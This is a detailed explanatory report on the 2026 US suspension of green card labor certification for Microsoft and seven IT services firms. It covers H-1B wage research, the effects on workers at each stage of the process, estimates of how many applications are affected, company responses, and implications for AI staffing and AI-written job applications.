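A company that cannot bring in a foreign worker may hire that person in another country instead. Britta Glennon, also at Wharton, tested this in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024) by combining H-1B records with government data on US multinational companies and their foreign branches. She looked at what happened after the annual limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 visas in 2004, and at companies that lost in the later lotteries.

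Companies that depended more on H-1B workers expanded more abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. On average, they added three or four jobs in their foreign branches for every ten visas they failed to get. The most international companies added close to ten.

Microsoft and the IT services firms all have large operations overseas, so the higher rate may apply to them. That weakens the case for restrictions as a way to create American jobs, since many of the blocked positions would move abroad. Hernandez says companies move these jobs "because there aren't enough U.S.-born workers in these areas". Glennon's results do not establish that reason, since a company could also move a job because foreign staff cost less or because it wants one particular person.

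### Are H-1B workers cheaper?

ABC News quotes Vance as saying that Microsoft's foreign workers earn wages "far below the average for American citizens". Taken literally, this is wrong for H-1B workers as a group. Their median income is $133,000 a year, according to PBS News, roughly twice that of a typical full-time US worker. Associated Press' *The Trump administration is suspending Microsoft from a green card program* (2026) reports a more plausible version of his claim, that the foreign workers earn less than Americans in the same position.

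Microsoft says it pays H-1B employees the same as others who do comparable work. The law requires employers to pay an H-1B worker at least as much as their own similar employees or the prevailing wage for the area, whichever is higher. Microsoft also told ABC News that its wages are "among the highest of all H-1B filings", which compares its foreign workers with other companies' foreign workers, not with Americans at Microsoft. The company has not published pay data that would let outsiders check its more important claim, that H-1B employees earn the same as colleagues doing comparable work.

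Daniel Costa and Ron Hira argue that the legal minimum is too low to protect Americans. The Labor Department sets four wage levels for each occupation and area, based on experience and responsibility. When Costa and Hira wrote *H-1B visas and prevailing wage levels* (2020) for the Economic Policy Institute, a research group with ties to labor unions, the lowest two levels were the 17th and 34th percentiles of local pay, both below the median. They found that employers assigned 60% of H-1B positions to these levels in fiscal year 2019. At Microsoft and Amazon, the share was three-quarters or more.

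The wage levels are minimums, and Microsoft may pay well above them. Young engineers also belong on a lower level than experienced ones, so a company that recruits many recent graduates would have a high share of its workers on the lower levels even if it treated everyone equally. Costa and Hira therefore offer strong evidence of what the rules permit but weaker evidence of what Microsoft's workers earn.

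In *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (2026), George Borjas, a Harvard economist who has long argued that immigration lowers some Americans' wages, compared the actual pay of H-1B workers and similar US-born workers. Using government records for the first group and Census Bureau survey data for the second, he estimated that the H-1B workers earned about 16% less. If that is right, an employer can save a substantial amount by hiring a foreign worker for the six years of a visa, and a large fee would reduce that incentive.

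Such an estimate depends on how similar the two groups are. Survey data do not identify a worker's employer, skill or exact duties. They also include bonuses, which the salary on a visa petition may leave out, so they could exaggerate the gap at technology companies. Still, bonuses alone seem unlikely to explain a 16% difference, and the gap is consistent with the finding by Doran and his colleagues that average pay fell at firms that won visas.

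Part of the explanation may be that H-1B workers are less free to leave their employers. Vance calls them indentured because they must leave the country if they lose their job, although they normally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor. The National Foundation for American Policy objects that USCIS approved 68,167 changes of employer in fiscal year 2025. That is about one for every ten of the roughly 700,000 H-1B workers in the country. Calling them "indentured servants" is therefore an exaggeration, but changing jobs can still be riskier for them than for Americans, especially if they are waiting for a green card.

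### From H-1B research to labor certification

Nearly all of this research is about what happens when a company gets an additional H-1B worker. The October suspension blocks a later step, usually for someone the company already employs. Any effect on American employment would therefore come gradually, as foreign workers reach the end of their visas or decide to leave, and as others turn down offers from companies that cannot sponsor them.

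The suspension's effect on pay could even work against the government's aim, as Doug Rand objected. Sankar Mukhopadhyay and David Oxborrow estimated in *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card* (2012) that a green card raised an employer-sponsored immigrant's pay by about $11,860 a year, based on a survey of people who became permanent residents in 2003. If the suspension keeps Microsoft's H-1B employees on temporary visas for longer, they will probably remain cheaper to employ than they would be with green cards, and Americans who compete with them will gain less from the suspension than Vance suggested.

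## What happens to employees whose applications are stopped?

How much the suspension harms an employee depends mainly on how far the employer had got with the green card process by 8 October 2026 and how much time the employee has left on an H-1B visa. The suspension does not cancel anyone's visa or order anyone to leave the country. An employee with an approved immigrant petition may barely notice it, but one whose employer had not yet applied for labor certification falls further back in the green card queue every month and may have to stop working in the United States on reaching the six-year H-1B limit.

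Vance said that "the PERM program is how they stay" (McGowan, 2026, *Satya Nadella went from H-1B worker to Microsoft CEO*). He was talking about permanent residence, but labor certification also affects temporary stays. A worker whose application has been on file for a year can extend an H-1B visa past the normal limit.

### Effects by stage

| Stage on 8 October 2026 | What stops | What continues | How certain |
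|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet started | The employer cannot file, so the worker gets no priority date | H-1B work and renewals within the six years | High |
| Recruitment under way | Filing, while the advertisements go out of date | The employer may keep advertising | High, though the department could extend deadlines |
| Application pending | The department's review | The original priority date, if the department eventually certifies the job | Fairly high |
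| Certified, no petition filed | Nothing, on Sonderling's wording | The employer can file an immigrant petition within 180 days of certification | Fairly high |
| Petition approved | Nothing | The place in the queue, and H-1B extensions | High, unless the government finds fraud in the case |
| Green card application pending | Nothing | The immigration service's review | High, with the same exception |

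An employer that had begun recruiting by 8 October will have to repeat the labor market test, because any advertisement that ran before the announcement will be more than 180 days old when the suspension's initial term ends on 6 April 2027.

The Labor Department has sometimes relaxed these deadlines. After the 2025 government shutdown, it automatically gave 33 more days to employers whose recruitment or wage determinations were about to expire, according to *DOL Announces Accommodations for PERM and Other Filings* (2025) by the immigration law firm Fragomen. Fragomen also reported that the department allowed extra time early in the pandemic but let that policy lapse in May 2020 despite requests to keep it. Employers had no control over the delay in either case, and the department would probably be less generous to companies it suspects of fraud.

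The administration has not said how it will treat employees with pending applications, as Pereira noted in *US green card freeze* the day after the announcement. The workers would lose their priority dates if their applications were rejected, but not under the pause that Sonderling described.

A settlement may harm these employees more than the suspension itself. Cloudera's settlement required the company to withdraw some outstanding applications, and a worker whose application is withdrawn has to start again with a later priority date. Workers take no part in the negotiations between the companies and the government.

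If a worker has a certification but no petition, the employer must file the petition before the certification expires. A certification granted on 7 October 2026, the day before the announcement, expires around 5 April 2027. Employers appear free to use their existing certifications now, but one that waits for the investigation to end could lose every certification it held when the suspension began.

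The suspension does not affect green cards that the government has already approved, as the immigration specialist Swatilina Barik stressed in a post (Mullick, 2026, *US PERM suspension delays Green Card path for Indian tech workers*). Workers with approved petitions would be affected only if the government revoked their certification or petition, for example because it found fraud in the original application.

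Workers at the last stage face a separate problem. Many rely on work permits while their green card applications are pending, and in late 2025 the immigration service began requiring more frequent renewals. It also ended the grace periods that had let people keep working while a renewal was delayed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Immigrant Vetting Squeezes Employers, Pushes Out Workers* (2026). A worker who also maintains H-1B status can keep working if the permit lapses.

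### The six-year limit and its exceptions

Many people wait far longer than six years for a green card. The American Competitiveness in the Twenty-first Century Act, passed in 2000, therefore lets some of them keep extending their H-1B status. The employment law firm Littler identifies two provisions:

- **One-year extensions, under section 106(a).** A worker qualifies once 365 days have passed since an employer filed the labor certification application or the immigrant petition. The extensions can continue until the government makes a final decision.
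- **Extensions of up to three years, under section 104(c).** A worker qualifies with an approved immigrant petition if the limits on green cards by country of birth are all that stands in the way.

An application that the department accepted before the suspension should still count towards the 365 days. The law counts from the date of filing, as the University of Toledo's *Employment Based Immigration Handbook* also notes, and doesn't require anyone to be working on the case. A suspended application has also had no final decision. An employee whose application was six months old on 8 October should therefore qualify for a one-year extension from about April 2027, and for another each year after that if the suspension continues.

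USCIS does not appear to have confirmed this reading, but the agency would need a reason to reject it, since Congress created the one-year extension for people caught in government delays. If the Labor Department denies the application or the employer withdraws it, the employee loses the basis for the extension, so a long suspension is safer than a quick denial for someone already past six years.

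An application that the department refuses to accept has no filing date, so the 365 days never begin. An employer could submit one anyway and argue later that the department had no power to refuse it, but a worker could not safely rely on the employer winning that argument.

The three-year extension is better for most workers, but its legal basis is slightly weaker because the statute says the government "may grant" it, while the one-year extension is mandatory for those who qualify. In early 2018, reports that USCIS might end extensions beyond six years alarmed workers in the green card queue, including some at Microsoft. The agency said the reports were false, according to Microsoft's *Why reforms are needed to improve the immigration system for visa holders* (2018). More recently, USCIS has proposed to stop deferring to its earlier approvals when it considers extensions, according to Law360's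 *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa Extension Petitions*. Both extensions would remain available, but an officer could reconsider whether the job qualifies for an H-1B visa.

### An engineer whose visa runs out in March 2028

Suppose a Microsoft engineer reaches the six-year H-1B limit on 1 March 2028, and the company had not applied for her labor certification before the suspension began. For her to continue into a seventh year without a break, Microsoft must apply at least 365 days earlier, by about 1 March 2027. If the suspension ends on 6 April 2027, the company misses that date by five weeks.

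Five weeks is the best case, and assumes that Microsoft obtains a wage determination and advertises her job during the suspension so that it can file on the first day. If Microsoft starts only in April, the wage determination and the labor market test will take about five months, and it will file in September 2027.

The engineer can still use the exception later if she misses the date. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes the requirement as filing at least 365 days before the limit, which avoids a gap in work. But people who previously held H-1B status can also use the exception once 365 days have passed since filing. With an application filed on 6 April 2027, she would qualify in early April 2028. She could not work on an H-1B visa during the five weeks between reaching her limit and qualifying.

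She can probably close that gap with her travel records. The six years count only time spent in the United States, so an employer can ask USCIS to add back each full day that a worker spent abroad. If the engineer visited her family for three weeks in each of five years, she can recover 105 days, which moves her limit to mid-June 2028 and her application deadline to mid-June 2027. Microsoft would then have ten weeks after the suspension ended. That is enough for a labor market test if it already had the wage determination, but not enough to start from the beginning.

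If the government extended the suspension to October 2027, her recovered days would no longer be enough. She would have several other options:

- **Work abroad for the same company.** Time at a foreign office does not count towards the six years, as Bloomberg Government's *Rolling Tech Layoffs Snag Green Card Prospects for H-1B Workers* (2023) explains, so she could save what remains of her H-1B time until she is eligible for an extension. Coming back could be expensive if she needed a new petition from abroad and the government had by then revived or replaced its $100,000 fee.
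- **Petition for herself.** If she qualifies for one of the routes without labor certification, an approved petition would also let her extend her H-1B for up to three years, provided that people born in her country face a queue.
- **Switch to an O-1 visa.** This temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability has no annual cap and no fixed maximum stay, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigrant Visa Pause Tests Employers, but Some Doors Remain Open*. Most engineers would not meet the standard.
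- **Become her husband's dependent.** If he has an H-1B visa of his own, she could take H-4 status, which is for the spouses and children of H-1B workers. She could live in the country but would not necessarily be able to work.

Another employer could also sponsor her, but by early December 2026 it would have to hurry. The wage determination alone would probably take until early March 2027. If the new company advertised the job while it waited for the determination, it might just meet the original deadline. Her recovered days would make this much easier.

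An engineer who has used only a year or so of her H-1B time would have little reason to worry about the limit yet, though she would still lose time in the queue. When Google stopped filing new applications after its layoffs in 2023, the immigration lawyer Davis Bae told Bloomberg Government that the pause was only an inconvenience for such workers.

### Why delay costs workers born in India the most

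A six-month suspension delays the green card by about six months for someone born in a country with little or no queue. The delay can be longer for someone born in India, because the cutoff date does not advance at a steady rate. If it advances six months a year, a worker whose priority date is six months later will wait an extra year.

In May 2026 The Spokesman-Review described Abhyankar, a Seattle-area technology worker and one of the Indian workers still waiting behind the 2014 cutoff date. He came to the United States as a graduate student in 2014, and his employer began to sponsor him in 2017. He did not expect a green card any time soon and thought he would eventually return to India. A colleague whose employer files in April 2027 would join the queue about ten years after him.

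New applicants could wait much longer than the twelve years that people now at the front have waited, because so many have joined since. David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that favors more immigration, estimated in 2023 that about 1.1 million people from India were in the employment-based backlog, including family members. He calculated that a new Indian applicant would have to wait 134 years at the current limits. No one will wait that long, because people leave the queue when they move away, marry an American or qualify in another category, and Congress could change the limits. But the estimate means that many Indian engineers who join now will never reach the front.

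The suspension may do Indian workers more immediate harm by keeping them from getting an immigrant petition than by delaying their green cards. A few months add little to a queue longer than a career, but the petition helps workers long before the green card arrives. It lets them extend their H-1B visas for three years at a time and makes it easier to change employers, and they usually cannot get it without labor certification.

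### Changing employers or losing a job

The eight firms' employees can escape the suspension by moving to another employer. An H-1B worker may start a new job as soon as the new employer files its own petition. What happens to the green card process depends on the stage it has reached:

- **Before the immigrant petition is approved.** The new employer has to begin again, and the worker gets a new priority date.
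- **After approval.** The new employer still needs its own labor certification and petition, but the worker normally keeps the old priority date. A finding of fraud in the first case can take it away.
- **When the green card application has been pending for 180 days.** The worker can move to the same or a similar kind of job without a new labor certification.

The choice between staying and leaving is easy for an employee whose process had not started, because they have no place in the queue to give up. It is hardest for those with pending applications. If an employee whose application has been on file since November 2025 leaves in January 2027, and the new employer takes five months to file, the new priority date will be about a year and a half later than the old one. By staying, the employee could keep the earlier date, but only if the suspension ends and the department grants the certification.

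The employer that requests a one-year H-1B extension does not have to be the one that filed the labor certification application. Someone who leaves Microsoft could therefore use its pending application to stay past the six-year H-1B limit while the new employer prepares its own, as long as Microsoft does not withdraw it. Companies have little reason to maintain applications for former employees, so the worker would need Microsoft's cooperation.

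Losing a job is more urgent. An H-1B worker who is laid off normally has 60 days to find a new sponsor, or less if the current H-1B approval expires sooner. A worker who finds no sponsor in time must change to another status or leave the country. NWSidebar's *Pink Slips and Green Cards* (2023), written during earlier technology layoffs, noted that these workers can lose their home in the country as well as their income.

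An approved immigrant petition also makes a large difference to a worker who is laid off. Once the approval is 180 days old, the former employer can no longer undo it just by withdrawing the petition, so the worker can use it to support extensions with a new employer. A worker laid off while the labor certification application is still pending has no such protection. The suspension keeps people in that weaker position, and the risk is real at Microsoft, which has laid off employees repeatedly since 2025.

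People who have not yet joined one of the eight firms can protect themselves more easily. Pereira advises candidates to ask when the company would file and what would happen if the suspension continued, and to get the answers in writing before they sign.

### Spouses and children

An H-1B worker's spouse and unmarried children under 21 can live in the country on H-4 visas, which depend on the worker's status. If the engineer in the example has to leave in March 2028, her family's permission to stay ends as well, unless they have visas of their own.

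The suspension can affect a spouse's career sooner than that. Under existing rules, H-4 spouses may apply for permission to work only once the H-1B worker has an approved immigrant petition or a one-year extension beyond the six-year limit. A delay in labor certification delays the petition, which can keep a qualified spouse out of work for just as long.

Children can lose their place in the queue when they turn 21, because they no longer count as dependents and must find another visa, often a student visa. The Child Status Protection Act subtracts the time the government spent on the immigrant petition from the child's age, but not the time spent waiting for labor certification. If the wait stayed at twelve years, a family that joined the Indian queue when a child was eight would reach the front when the child was 20. A suspension that set the family back a year or more in the queue could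 make that child too old to qualify.

If a worker born in India is married to someone born in a country with a shorter queue, the couple can normally use the spouse's country of birth instead, which can greatly shorten their wait.

### How many people are affected?

The Labor Department publishes data on the applications it has decided, including each employer's name, but not how many each employer has pending, so any estimate of the number of stopped applications has to start from past decisions.

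The department ruled on 3,161 Microsoft applications in fiscal year 2025, according to an analysis by the technology news site GeekWire that McGowan cites. Suppose Microsoft continued to file at that rate. At the autumn 2026 averages of 300 to 360 days per application, the number pending at any time would be:

3,161 × 300/365 = about 2,600

3,161 × 360/365 = about 3,100

The true figure could be lower, because decisions in 2025 mostly reflect applications from 2024 or earlier. Ellis' *Microsoft Corporation PERM & Green Card Filings*, a tally by an immigration services company, lists only 1,024 Microsoft filings for 2025. That is probably an undercount if it relies on the department's published data, which would leave out 2025 applications still awaiting a decision. But employers in general were also filing less. The U.S. Department of Labor's *PERM Selected Statistics FY2026 Q1* shows 30,749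 new applications in the last three months of 2025, down about 10%.

Sonderling's total of more than 100,000 certifications for the eight firms since 2009 works out to roughly 5,600 a year. The same calculation gives 4,600 to 5,600 pending applications, or 4 to 5% of the 120,429 pending from all employers at the end of June 2026. This is less reliable than the estimate for Microsoft, because a long-run average may not reflect recent changes. The number may be lower, because Nasscom says few of its members' workers take this route. About 5,000 is a reasonable estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a couple of thousand.

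Each application normally represents one worker, so the number of people affected is higher when spouses and children are counted. At the firms' long-run rate, each month of suspension prevents about 470 more applications, and the workers those applications would have covered don't get a priority date while they wait.

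## What has it meant for the companies and their work on AI?

Microsoft has much more to lose from the suspension than the Indian firms do. At its 2025 filing rate, it would account for more than half of the roughly 470 applications the suspension prevents each month, while Tata Consultancy Services says it has filed fewer than ten in two years. The suspension will probably have little short-term effect on American AI as a whole, because the specialist AI laboratories can still sponsor workers and many leading researchers don't need labor certification. But Microsoft may find it harder to recruit and keep ordinary AI engineers.

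### How much each firm uses the program

Microsoft files more applications than any other employer and probably has 2,600 to 3,100 pending. It described about 1,200 new H-1B employees as 1% of its US workforce, which implies a workforce of about 120,000. The pending applications therefore cover 2 to 3% of its US staff. The suspension also matters to employees for whom Microsoft had not yet filed, who are not included in this estimate.

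Tata Consultancy Services said its applications "were in single digits in the last two years" and that it expected no effect on its staffing plans or clients (Business Standard's *PERM suspension won't affect workforce strategy, customer engagements*, 2026). Two days after the announcement, Infosys said it did not expect a material impact (Business Standard's *Infosys sees no material impact from US suspension of PERM applications*, 2026). In its stock exchange filing, the company said it would disclose more if regulations required it (Prokerala's *Infosys doesn't see material impact from US government's PERM suspension*, 2026). "Material" means large enough to matter to investors, and Infosys employs more than 300,000 people, so hundreds of them could lose their route to a green card without making its statement false.

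Adobe, Cognizant, Wipro, HCL Technologies and Capgemini do not appear to have released figures for their own filings.

Nasscom, the Indian industry body, says its members have hired more Americans and reduced their use of H-1B visas, so fewer of their employees go on to seek green cards (Free Press Journal's *'H-1B To Green Card Transitions Remain Limited'*, 2026). Visa figures support the claim about H-1B use. Approvals for six large IT services firms fell by about 40% in a year, to 11,041 by March 2026 (analysis cited in Raj's *Trump targets Indian IT giants*, 2026). Cognizant had 3,510 approvals by the end of June 2026, compared with 9,413 in 2020, although the 2026 figure probably covers only nine months (Kulkarni's *Cognizant hit by US visa crackdown*, 2026).

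But this decline cannot explain why Tata Consultancy Services almost never applied for certification in fiscal year 2025, when it received about 6,000 H-1B approvals. The company evidently does not sponsor most of its H-1B workers for green cards, perhaps because it expects them to return to India when their assignments end. The suspension therefore hardly affects the practice the company's critics most dislike, staffing American projects with temporary workers. It could still matter to an investigation of applications from earlier years, when the company may have filed more.

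### The reaction of investors

Indian technology shares rose on 9 October, their first trading day after the announcement. Kumar attributes the rally to good quarterly results from Tata Consultancy Services in *IT Stocks Defy Concerns Over US Green Card Restrictions* (2026). By mid-morning the company's shares had gained 5.46%, and the Nifty IT index, which tracks ten Indian technology companies, had gained 3.39%. The US-listed shares of Infosys and Wipro had already recovered, according to Business Today's *TCS, Infosys, Wipro, HCL Tech, Coforge* (2026).

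Good results at one company could have hidden investors' worries about the suspension, so it helps to compare the suspended firms with their competitors. Kumar's prices show three suspended firms, Wipro, Infosys and HCL Technologies, up an average of 2.9%. Five unsuspended companies in the index (LTIMindtree, Coforge, Mphasis, Persistent Systems and Tech Mahindra) rose by an average of 3.2%. A difference of 0.3 percentage points on one morning could easily be chance. If investors had expected serious damage, the suspended firms should have done noticeably worse.

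The rally continued, and EconoTimes' *India’s Nifty IT Index Gains 16% From Sept. 30 Through Oct. 22* (2026) again gives quarterly results as one reason. Kumar's figures imply that the index stood at about 27,700 on 8 October, almost the same as at the end of September, so nearly all of that gain came after the suspension. The index was still down about 16% for the year in mid-October, so investors evidently had larger concerns about the industry than green cards.

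### Brad Smith's reply

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, responded to the government in an interview with Politico on 14 October, during an AI summit in Dublin. He said that someone had misinformed Vice President Vance and that Microsoft had hired more than 9,000 US-born workers in the previous year. Those workers had been "left out of the narrative", he said, according to IANS's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith hits back at Vance over H-1B, green-card curbs* (2026).

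That number helps show how much of Microsoft's hiring involves H-1B visas, which the company's first statement did not. If Microsoft hired 9,000 US-born workers and about 1,200 on H-1B visas, the H-1B workers made up about 12% of the two groups together. The figures may cover different years, and they leave out naturalized citizens, green card holders and foreign graduates still on student visas. They also don't show how many of the 9,000 got engineering jobs, the kind H-1B workers usually hold.

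Smith said the "vast majority" of Microsoft's green card applications were for long-time employees and blamed the length of the backlog. His description of the applicants fits how labor certification usually works, but his explanation is weaker. Most workers join the queue only when their employer applies for certification, so the backlog explains why they have been at Microsoft so long when they get a green card, but not why the company waited to apply.

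He also warned that blocking green cards could cripple the American technology industry for more than a generation, IANS reports, and said he worried about "signals that send the most talented next wave" of AI engineers to other countries. This is a forecast by an executive who wants the suspension lifted, and his published remarks don't estimate how many engineers would go elsewhere.

As evidence, Smith cited the White House ceremony at which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, received a medal on the day of the suspension. Five of the six people honored had come to the United States as immigrants. *Microsoft President Brad Smith warns Trump’s Green Card restrictions could hurt tech* (Quasim, 2026) reports Smith's claim that the five together represented more than a quarter of the market value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. This is a strong argument for admitting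 talented immigrants, but a much weaker one about the suspension, which temporarily closes one route to a green card at eight employers. It also has no bearing on whether Microsoft ran its labor market tests honestly.

The administration does not appear to have responded to Smith's figures. The closest thing to a reply was Inspector General D'Esposito's joke in November about Microsoft's H-1B applications and its Outlook outage. Gooding notes that some people on social media connected the outage with the company's layoffs, though it was unclear whether staffing played a part. Microsoft blamed a technical issue that it said was unrelated to a cyberattack or AI.

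### The voluntary exit offer

On 26 October, less than three weeks after the suspension, Microsoft confirmed that it was offering severance pay to about 60,000 employees, or 27% of its 223,000 full-time staff, if they left voluntarily. According to Blake, the offer went to employees at vice president level and below on selected teams in the United States, Canada, India and the United Kingdom. The teams included finance, human resources, Xbox, Windows and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Employees had until the first week of December 2026 to decide, and Microsoft does not appear to have said how many accepted.

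The company had already laid off staff in July and offered voluntary departures to about 9,000 US employees. It described the new offer as a way to give people more choice about their careers.

Outside commentators saw a connection with AI. Alex Beene, who teaches financial literacy at the University of Tennessee at Martin, told Blake that people feared companies would fund their growing AI spending by employing fewer workers. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, said Microsoft was treating its workers as an expense that stood in the way of its next big investment. Neither man is reported to have offered evidence from inside the company.

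If they are right, Vance's account of the layoffs is at best incomplete. A company that cuts jobs to pay for data centers, or because AI tools now do some of the work, would cut them whether or not it employed foreigners. Stopping green cards would not bring those jobs back. But a company that needs to save money on staff also has a reason to prefer cheaper workers, so AI spending does not rule out the replacement Vance alleges.

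The exit offer may also distort future comparisons of foreign and American staff at Microsoft. An H-1B worker who accepts has to find another sponsor quickly and could lose a pending certification application, so accepting is less risky for an American. If Americans accept more often for that reason, the foreign share of Microsoft's workforce will rise even if the company hires no one.

### Political responses

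Two Democratic members of Congress from the Seattle area, Pramila Jayapal and Suzan DelBene, objected on the day of the announcement. Jayapal, the senior Democrat on the House immigration subcommittee, once held an H-1B visa and says she represents tens of thousands of Microsoft workers. DelBene is a former Microsoft executive. Their statements appear in IANS's *US lawmakers slam Trump administration for suspending tech firms green card route* (2026).

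Jayapal argued that the certification process already includes steps to keep it from harming American jobs. The written rules do include them, but the government alleges that companies evade those rules. DelBene called the suspension a "biased and punitive misuse of the law" that would do nothing about H-1B abuse. She is right that the eight firms can still hire H-1B workers, though the jobs may attract fewer foreigners without the prospect of a green card.

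Ortutay reports that some of President Trump's supporters have long wanted tougher limits on these programs, which they say undercut American students and workers. Before October, some had asked for action against more companies, and D'Esposito's November forecast of further suspensions suggests they may get it.

Members of both parties have raised concerns about layoffs and visas. In September 2025, Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, wrote to ten large employers, including Microsoft, Cognizant and Tata Consultancy Services, to ask why they were seeking H-1B workers while laying off staff.

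India's foreign ministry said the American measures "do not advance the shared ambitions of both countries", according to IANS. India has a stake because Indians hold most H-1B visas. An Indian diaspora group in the United States asked Trump to preserve the certification route.

### How much does AI work depend on foreign-born staff?

Neither Microsoft nor the leading AI laboratories appear to have said how many people on their AI teams were born abroad or hold temporary visas. Existing figures mostly cover researchers, who are a small part of the workforce behind an AI product.

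*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), by MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, covers researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. MacroPolo treated them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. Of those working at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. All eleven researchers Meta named when it set up a superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025 were immigrants, The New York Times reported that November.

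These figures show that American AI research relies heavily on people who grew up in other countries. But they overstate how many of those people depend on labor certification, because some have been citizens for years and others work at universities or qualify for a green card in another way.

The green card routes that don't require certification suit prominent researchers. An engineer who keeps a cluster of AI chips running, prepares training data or builds a model into Microsoft Word has usually published little and would find it harder to qualify. Microsoft surely employs many more of these engineers than prominent researchers. AI laboratories also sponsor people through certification. OpenAI called its own program critical when it settled with the Justice Department in August.

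The strongest reason to expect a small effect on AI is that the suspension covers few of the companies that develop it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can all still apply for certification. Microsoft has relied on OpenAI's models for much of the AI in its products, so its AI business does not depend only on its own researchers. A frustrated engineer who leaves Microsoft for Google is a loss to Microsoft but still works in the United States.

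Leading researchers have also been slow to leave the country. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, reported in 2025 that of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who were at US institutions in 2019, 87 still were, despite years of tension over visas and security.

That record covers people who had already built careers in America, while Smith's warning is mainly about those who have yet to choose where to build one. A student deciding between Seattle and Toronto has to guess what the rules will be for the next decade, and D'Esposito has said that more employers may lose access. If the government also suspended Google or OpenAI, engineers would have fewer places to go, and the argument that the effect is small would be much weaker. So far there appears to be no published evidence of AI engineers turning down American jobs because of the October suspension.

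### Will the firms move work abroad?

None of the eight appears to have announced that it is moving jobs abroad because of the suspension, but commentators predict that some will. Raj expects that Indian IT firms could do more of their routine work in India, hire Americans where a client needs someone on site, and save sponsorship for specialists in fields such as AI and cybersecurity. Vineet Nayar, a former chief executive of HCL Technologies, also commented on the movement of work to India in Business Today's *'More American tech work moving to India'* (2026). His view is one executive's opinion, but it agrees with the research on what multinational companies did after earlier visa restrictions.

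When Microsoft opened a development center near Vancouver in 2007, it said the office would help it keep skilled people who had trouble with US immigration rules. It could use its offices in Canada or India the same way for employees who reach the six-year H-1B limit, since an AI engineer can work from Vancouver almost as easily as from Redmond.

IT services firms also have reasons to hire in the United States. Tata Consultancy Services plans to recruit 15,000 people there over five years. In September, Cognizant announced that it would hire 1,500 American graduates and create new kinds of jobs for the "AI era", according to Prokerala's *US suspends Cognizant green card filings* (2026). D'Esposito announced Cognizant's suspension the next day. He had probably decided to act before he saw the plan, but the timing must have discouraged any company that hoped to satisfy the government with a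 hiring pledge.

AI may change these firms' need for staff more than the suspension does. Tata Consultancy Services says AI work now brings in $3.1 billion a year, more than 10% of its revenue. If AI tools let it complete projects with fewer programmers, it will need fewer people in both India and the United States, and visa policy will have less influence on where its staff work.

### AI-written job applications

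AI has also made the labor market test harder to run. Job seekers can now use AI tools to write a résumé for each vacancy and send out hundreds of applications. Duane Morris' *AI in Hiring* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, says that many of these applications contain standard wording, exaggerated qualifications or claims that are hard to check, and that some are duplicates.

A company hiring in the ordinary way can skim applications and stop once it finds someone good, but in a labor market test it has to consider every US applicant and justify each rejection. If a software job attracted 1,000 applications and each took ten minutes to assess, one vacancy would need about 167 hours of work, or roughly a month of one person's time.

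Duane Morris warns that an employer may not reject people merely because AI seems to have written their résumés. An honest engineer may use AI to improve a résumé, and the legal test is whether that engineer can do the job. The employer must still check each applicant against the minimum requirements it advertised and allow for skills the person could learn on the job. AI can produce large numbers of résumés that suggest someone may be qualified but leave the matter unclear. In such cases, appeal decisions dating from 1990 require the employer to find out more, usually through an interview.

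Employers might want to use AI to sort the applications, but a screening tool might reject a capable engineer because of a missing keyword or a gap in employment, neither of which is a lawful reason if the advertisement did not mention it. The company must also be able to explain why it turned each person down, in case of a Labor Department audit. Duane Morris recommends that a person review every rejection. Applicants have already challenged automated screening in ordinary hiring. More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination case against Workday, which sells recruitment software, though no court has made a final ruling.

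The enforcement campaign makes the problem of automated applications worse for employers. Other companies are likely to copy the online postings and electronic applications that OpenAI's settlement requires, to avoid accusations of hiding jobs. Those changes make vacancies easier for Americans to find, but also much easier for automated tools to apply to. A company might now argue that asking for applications by post is a sensible way to keep out spam. That would not excuse Facebook, which asked for postal applications before such tools were common. It would also be a weak defense for a company that accepts online applications for all its other jobs.

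Government officials may soon have to handle the same volume of AI-written résumés. If the Labor Department adopts its November proposal to collect every US applicant's résumé, its officers will have to read these too, or find a reliable way to sort them.
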